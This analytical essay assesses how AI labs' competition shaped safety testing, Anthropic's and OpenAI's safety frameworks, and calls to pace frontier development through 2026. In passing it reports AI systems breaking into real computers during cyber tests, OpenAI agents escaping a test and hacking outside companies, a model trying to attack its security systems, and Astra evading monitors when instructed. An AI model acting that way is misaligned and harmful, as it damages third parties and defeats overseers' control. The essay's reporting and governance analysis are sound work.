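The October review was itself limited, since METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had also disagreed with the company in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research (METR, 2026).

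METR had much more access in November and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that danger.

METR says in a companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so METR could not show the public most of its reasons. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". By the company's own account, then, competition directly limited what the public could learn about safety. The motive is reasonable, because publishing the details might have sped up the race.

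### Competition or automation?

The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI had shortened its tests to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The timing is consistent with their account, since the article appeared during one of the few periods when OpenAI was behind. Google had just taken the lead on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI regained it with o3 shortly after the article came out. But this is only one coincidence, and OpenAI had planned o3 before Google's model appeared.

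Automation alone does not seem to explain why the tests became shorter. Testers said the tests had also become less thorough, and faster software does not explain why OpenAI left its newer models out of the fine-tuning tests. But testers whose manual work has been cut may not see how much testing is now automated.

Automated checks can review far more material than people can. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, after which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant. A person reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would need more than 17 years to review those 9.2 million.

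But an earlier automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents and missed a fourth. Anthropic discovered the fourth, from January, while assembling transcripts to share with METR in August. The wider scan found nothing else as serious.

The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from the same summer. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research systems, after one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. X-Risk Daily reported the same week that OpenAI had also delayed a release, citing a safety review. OpenAI slowed down while it was trailing Anthropic, whose Claude Fable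 5 was ahead on Epoch AI's index at the time.

The interruption was short, since GPT-6 Astra was tied for first on another index by early September. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful after such a public accident. Still, a test result and an accident both prompted a leading developer to change its plans in the middle of a race. That is a problem for a simple version of the 2023 argument, in which caution can only make a company fall behind.

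The prediction that some developers would be tempted to take shortcuts on safety has **partly held**. OpenAI shortened its tests in 2025 and skipped one it had committed to, and people familiar with the process blamed competition. But that evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources at one company. By late 2026, the leading developers were testing for more dangers and letting outsiders see far more. Even so, METR's work at Anthropic suggests that even the better tests cannot yet support much confidence.

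## Could a cautious developer keep its promises and survive?

Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that competition will probably push careful companies to behave like everyone else. They also claimed that rigorous safety procedures slow a company down, so it risks losing to less careful rivals. Either claim could be true without the other, since a company could abandon its principles and prosper, or keep them and go bankrupt.

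The Overview used OpenAI and Anthropic to illustrate the first claim. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no need to earn a financial return. In 2019 it adopted a structure that capped its investors' profits, because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left to found Anthropic, which also decided that it had to sell products. In October 2025 OpenAI went further, turning its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation and removing the cap.

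OpenAI's history is weaker evidence than it looks. Training large models costs more than donors are likely to give, so OpenAI would probably have needed investors even without rivals. Also, changing its legal form was not a lapse in safety. Anthropic is a better test because it wrote down, three months after the Overview came out, what it would do if its safeguards fell behind.

### The promise to pause

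In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a leading AI developer. A safety framework is a company's public policy on which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Anthropic's policy used if-then rules. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company had to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level. It spelled out levels 2 and 3 but left the higher ones largely undefined, because models that dangerous were still several generations away.

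Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Anthropic as saying it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were not ready. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out.

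But the policy always had an exception for rivals' behaviour, and the exception grew, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' behaviour changes this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
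| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or release the model | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general commitment to pause | Anthropic will delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards |

Anthropic also loosened some details of its rules, according to its own list of updates (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. Both changes made the rules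 easier to meet, though Anthropic did not mention competitors in explaining either one.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic removed the general commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also begun putting competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. No company could build some of the stronger safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, says that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security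 agencies.

Two of these problems would exist even if there were only one AI company. Its biology tests would be just as ambiguous, and it still could not build the strongest security, but it could respond by waiting. A company with rivals risks falling behind if it waits, so a missing safeguard becomes a reason to change the rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes this argument, attributing the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

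Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between keeping the promise and staying competitive, because it expected to face that choice.

But the old rules seemed to be becoming inconvenient. On 10 February, Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing their own aims. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one. The change saved it little work, because it had already chosen to publish a report on the same danger, but it removed an obligation that was close to taking effect.

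### The new rules about rivals

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own commitments include its existing level 3 safeguards, which it did not weaken. It moved its planned protection against theft by foreign states to the industry recommendations.

An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to competitors in three situations:

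- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

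The first two apply only to models that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. Even then, they do not apply in a close race against at least one careless rival. The industry was roughly in that situation during 2026, when a new model typically led for a matter of weeks. Being careful only if others are is a sensible way to encourage cooperation, but it offers no protection in the case that worried Hendrycks and colleagues.

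Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had honoured this statement of intent.

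Other revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also narrowed access to the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It twice redefined its threshold for automated research, which it said had been difficult to specify.

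### Critics and defenders

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. But he would rather the company retreat openly than quietly just before a release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, said he never had any faith in the policy. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, recalled being told by employees not to worry because Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and said that when the company abandoned that idea, the scaling policy became the new reassurance.

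The policy's defenders argue that an unrealistic promise can do harm. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. Under the old rules, admitting a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. The new risk reports let the company say the danger is too high even when it continues. Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be.

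Williams and Freund still worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public and governments in a way that a worrying paragraph in a risk report will not. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding new forms of transparency.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much blame Anthropic deserves. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company responsible for having made it. Neither side expected the written rules to stop a leading company while its rivals carried on, which is close to what the Overview predicted.

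### OpenAI's exception, and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. This last condition would stop OpenAI from matching a careless rival, but it could still lower its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

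In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used the 2025 definitions to assess GPT-6 Astra that summer. It is unclear whether the new version will keep the clause.

Astra tested a stricter part of the framework, which has two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them in 2025, as the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

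On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, the first model to reach that point. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that on 18 August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

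OpenAI argued that its new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests meant to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks, with their usual safeguards off, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

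But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol has, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers tell it to. Those monitors are among the safeguards OpenAI relied on to justify the release.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It stopped its largest run and accepted what it called great cost and delays, but it did not halt all development. Some work on Astra continued in August under stricter controls while the company was still putting its new requirements into effect. The 2025 framework did not say what a Critical standard had to contain, so OpenAI was writing the standard while it was assessing Astra against it. OpenAI's leaders also make the final decision on whether safeguards are good enough, although its board can reverse that decision.

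OpenAI did not cite a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason to release Astra, and it remained willing to delay releases. At the end of September, it pulled another release over security worries, which probably set back GPT-6.1 (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was a leap forward in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lawfare reported that three days later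 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

Anthropic was showing a form of restraint by delaying a general release until it had safeguards, as the 2023 policy prescribed. It has also kept part of the restriction. In November it released the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The public got the version with strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research had to apply for the other.

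No written rule seems to have required the delay. Version 3.0 of the policy did not cover hacking, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had removed its earlier references to cyber operations. Anthropic therefore showed more restraint than its policy required, but outsiders could not have predicted this from the policy and cannot count on it happening again.

Limiting access to a model can also be good publicity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear, so the danger was at least partly real. The delay probably had a downside for Anthropic too, as Amodei has said. Fable 5 topped Epoch AI's index in June, so an earlier general release might have given Anthropic the lead about two months sooner.

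### Was there a race to the top?

Anthropic had hoped to change the incentives that the Overview described. It expected its policy to encourage a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. Anthropic thought other developers would adopt similar policies, which would become voluntary standards and eventually inform laws.

Much of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. The European Union, California and New York began requiring leading developers to publish such frameworks, and OpenAI released a separate document explaining how it complies with some of these rules. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that two of its new types of internal safety report resembled Anthropic's.

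The willingness to stop did not spread as easily. Anthropic broadened its exception for rivals' behaviour in October 2024, and OpenAI announced a similar one six months later. OpenAI may not have copied it, but each company had reserved the right to lower its standards if others had lower ones, whereas companies in a race to the top would treat a rival's weaker safeguards as a chance to stand out.

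Developers' handling of dangerous hacking abilities is more encouraging. Five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI had its own reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face, so it might have done the same without Anthropic's example.

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted these voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, with outside enforcement, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). He also wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

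The claim that competition would push careful companies to race too has **partly held**. So far, competition has weakened Anthropic's promises more than its practices. Anthropic withdrew its central promise, citing its rivals' likely behaviour as one reason, but it kept its existing safeguards. Both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed powerful models in 2026.

### What caution did to sales

Anthropic, the more cautious company, did well in the market. By spring 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI in sales to organisations, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. It had aimed for revenue at a rate of $30 billion a year by the end of 2026 and got there eight months early. OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users. This comparison of sales leaves out consumers, with whom ChatGPT gave OpenAI its early advantage, and doesn't show which company was closer to making a profit.

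Axios credits Anthropic's success to its coding tool, Claude Code, and doesn't mention safety. Some businesses may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution, especially if they let its AI work on private data. But the sales figures don't separate these customers from those who bought Claude because it wrote good code, so it's impossible to tell from them whether safety helped.

A cautious developer has been able to bear the cost of its safeguards. Anthropic said it had introduced its level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not be true of higher levels. Monitoring adds to the expense. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A careless rival could save that money, but a company with a much better product can afford to spend it.

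Carelessness has not reliably led to success either. The companies with F grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, including xAI and DeepSeek, had not overtaken the leaders, which had the best safety grades. This doesn't prove that caution helps companies succeed, because successful companies can afford larger safety teams. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that less scrupulous developers have a decisive advantage.

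Anthropic has never had to give up much for its caution. Its promise to pause was in effect for more than two years and never required it to stop. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would eventually force a pause, and by the time of version 3.0 the odds had fallen to about zero. Anthropic's sales are therefore weak evidence of how a company would fare if it stopped training for a year.

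Developers seem able to survive shorter delays. Corporate buyers told Axios they were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch as the rankings changed. A company that pauses could lose such customers quickly, but it could win them back with its next model. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 and was level with the leader again within weeks.

The claim that careful companies risk being out-competed **looks wrong** for the caution companies have tried so far, which includes extra safeguards and delays of up to about two months. No company has tested the claim by pausing for a long time while its rivals carried on, and Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it did not want to be the first to do so.

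## Has anyone managed to slow the race?

A company that won't stop alone might stop if its rivals had to stop too. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested three ways to do this. Regulation would hold every developer in a country to the same standard, so a careless company couldn't undercut a careful one. International agreements would do the same for countries. They thought governments might eventually have to take direct control of general-purpose AI, for example by developing it in a joint project like CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

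All three depend on governments. Anthropic and OpenAI had already called for some regulation, but in 2026 people at the leading AI companies went further and asked governments to help make a slowdown possible.

### From an open letter to a speed limit

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for its new abilities.

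A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 1,200 a day later. Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg all signed it. The letter's one request, as quoted by SmarterX, is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

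The signers wanted someone to create a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement included in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI held back its largest training run in August and moved resources to safety. On 6 September, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. But Kahn also quotes him as saying that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is "the need to build defensive systems".

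Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the company because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

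The chief executives followed within days. Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals, at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). On 12 September Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments to help set the pace of AI, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Altman replied that companies should start coordinating without waiting for new laws, and that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Demis Hassabis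 of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed the call.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again that month but did not disclose this until 30 November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It is hard to tell how much of this was caution. Demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with such a shortage gives up less by pausing a training run, since it may be able to use the computers to serve customers.

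### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei published a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his plan, a government agency could block a training run as well as a release.

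The newest idea is to limit how fast AI can help improve itself. After finishing a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, so that people had time to study it. Parekh writes that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version on its own.

Since 2024, a new leading model has typically stayed ahead for about seven weeks. The 14-day wait Amodei has imposed on his own company uses up a fraction of that lead, but the 60- to 90-day wait he wants the law to impose on everyone would outlast it. The Overview would expect a careful company to behave this way.

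People and older models would continue doing research during a wait. As a hypothetical example, if a new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would put the developer 45 days behind, because the model could have helped it finish the same work in 45 days. If the new model made little difference, the wait would cause almost no delay.

Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power developers use to research new capabilities. He now prefers to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards, an approach that rewards developers for making their models safer. Such a threshold is hard to measure. Anthropic twice redefined its own threshold for automated research in 2026, and an agency would have to define and measure one for companies with a strong interest in the result.

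Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal hours after Amodei's. They want developers to agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and to raise those limits only once the safeguards are ready (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Parekh points out that they name no waiting period, no role for government and no one to enforce the limits.

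### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because a power to block training comes close to a licensing system, and licences tend to favour companies that already have lawyers, safety teams and a relationship with the regulator. Anthropic also has a lot to protect. Its leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

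But the rules would most burden the few companies that train frontier models, including Anthropic, whose models would be among the first an agency could block. Self-interest also does little to explain Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic. Sacks's objection is a good reason to watch who writes the thresholds, but a weaker reason to have no thresholds.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That seems too strong, because OpenAI proposed its own limits the same day and members of Congress had put forward bills that would grant some of the same powers.

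Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different objection in September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. The Overview describes the same trap, but Bessent treated it as a reason to keep racing.

His argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a short delay. In July 2026, the best Chinese model was four to five months behind the best American ones. On the invented figures above, one 90-day wait would use up about a third of an American developer's lead. Three in a row would use up nearly all of it if Chinese developers did not wait too. Some of them would use the time to catch up faster by copying. So Amodei's plan could probably work for a while without China, but not indefinitely.

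Bessent also assumed that China's behaviour is fixed. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not itself restrict AI development, but the two governments would need this sort of contact before they could agree on anything larger. Amodei also wants the United States to restrict China's supply of chips, which is in tension with his wish for China to cooperate on safety.

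### Which rules bind anyone

By December 2026, governments had produced many documents about frontier AI, but few of them require developers to do anything, and even fewer could slow them down.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Could it slow a developer down? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers who offer models in the EU | Yes, regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |
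| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No, it mainly requires disclosure |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nobody | Only if a developer agrees to early government access |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, they kept two models off the market for 19 days |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nobody legally | No |
| Three bills before Congress | Nobody yet | Yes, if they pass |
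| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nobody | No |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, November 2026 | Nobody | No |

California's law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would earn in about 18 minutes at its spring 2026 revenue rate. This legal penalty for breaking a published promise did not exist in 2023, but the law does not limit how fast a developer can move.

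The European Union's AI Act has more force. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and from August 2026 the European Commission can fine them or have a model withdrawn from the European market. This power applies to what companies sell in Europe, so it would not directly stop a company from training a model in the United States and using it internally.

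The year's most forceful intervention came from the Trump administration, which opposes new AI rules. In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department used export controls to keep Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market from 12 June to 1 July, and OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, a Lawfare analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information.

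This episode shows that a government can stop a release almost overnight, but not that doing so makes the race safer. Developers cannot prepare for a test they don't know, and a rule that officials can apply to one company and not its rivals does not solve a collective action problem. Amodei wants a defined process for blocking models partly to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

Trump turned to self-regulation on 29 September, when leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. None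 of these commitments limits how fast they build AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

### Three bills and an old argument about the states

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, though *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described the act in July as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework of its kind. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

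The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It is also the only one that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so it comes closest to what the Overview called for. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In the 18 months before December 2026, the best models went from roughly o3 to Fable 5.2, so by the time those measures started, the best models would be very different from the ones the drafters had studied.

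None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a change from June, when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House's policy framework, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would replace state laws with federal standards and create no new regulatory bodies.

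Supporters of a single federal rule have a reasonable argument. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, says the United States learned from earlier digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. A national rule would also serve the Overview's purpose by treating all American developers alike. But replacing state laws with a weak federal one would remove most of the binding American rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

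Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, so these bills may have better prospects in 2027. They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and he has resisted new safety rules. Amodei had complained in June about how slowly politics moves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares lawmakers to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello.

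### Declarations, and a CERN for AI

International coordination is further behind. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, so the agreement cannot do much about the race between those two leading countries.

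Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. This was only an appeal, and its deadline is late 2027.

The idea of public control has made the least progress. If governments built the most advanced AI together, companies would not need to rush to beat each other, and the governments could delay the project without losing a market. The risk is that whoever ran the project would hold enormous power. In OpenAI's essay, Altman and Brockman defend competition as a way to help prevent such a concentration of power. The Overview also warns, in its chapter on misuse, that a government or company could use AI to entrench itself.

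A joint project would also need its members to stop competing with it. In 2025 the European Commission compared its planned AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that it would build with private companies, to a CERN for AI, but its plan lacks that condition. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion and of Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua. The centres are meant to help Europe catch up, which adds a competitor to the race.

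### What happened to releases after September

Developers' release dates show no clear slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, version 5.1 by early September and version 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI pulled a release at the end of September, which probably delayed GPT-6.1, but by early December it had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. By then, Google had released Gemini 4.

Releases lag behind training, though. A company that slowed its training in September might not release fewer models until the following year, and it can keep releasing small updates to existing models while a larger training run is on hold. OpenAI's pauses in August and September are therefore better evidence of restraint than its releases are evidence against it. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reported in August that OpenAI was slowing its releases as well as its development, but a delay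 of some weeks is hard to see in such a crowded schedule.

One company is publicly known to have paused some of its work for a few weeks at a time. No comparable pause has been reported at Google, Meta, xAI or any other company in the field.

### Why they have not slowed down

One explanation, given in the Overview, is that each developer would slow down if the others did, but none can be sure that they will. Altman wants progress to be "slower than it otherwise could be", but a promise to do that would be hard to check, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it could otherwise go. Amodei's waiting period would be easier to check, because an evaluator inside the company could see when a model was finished and when researchers started using it.

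The developers also mean different things by slowing down. Coxon thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI should be racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Amodei wants a law that imposes delays but not a pause. Altman and Brockman want limits on superintelligence that still leave room for smarter AI. They could all sign a letter about building tools for pacing because it did not specify how slow the pace should be.

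Financial pressure works against all of these positions. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Two weeks later he said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That was a real concession, because public shareholders would have pressed for growth. But Basu reports that OpenAI was at the same time seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who were unlikely to want slower progress.

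If the race were purely a collective action problem, every developer should welcome a rule that bound all of them equally, but not all of them have. Amodei has asked for an agency that could stop his own company's training runs. OpenAI's chief scientist wants mandatory safety frameworks, but according to Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, the company has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI said it was voluntarily working on safeguards, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that it did not yet have such a policy. A company can sincerely want some rules and dislike a particular one, but lobbying against audits makes it harder to believe that only its rivals are holding it back.

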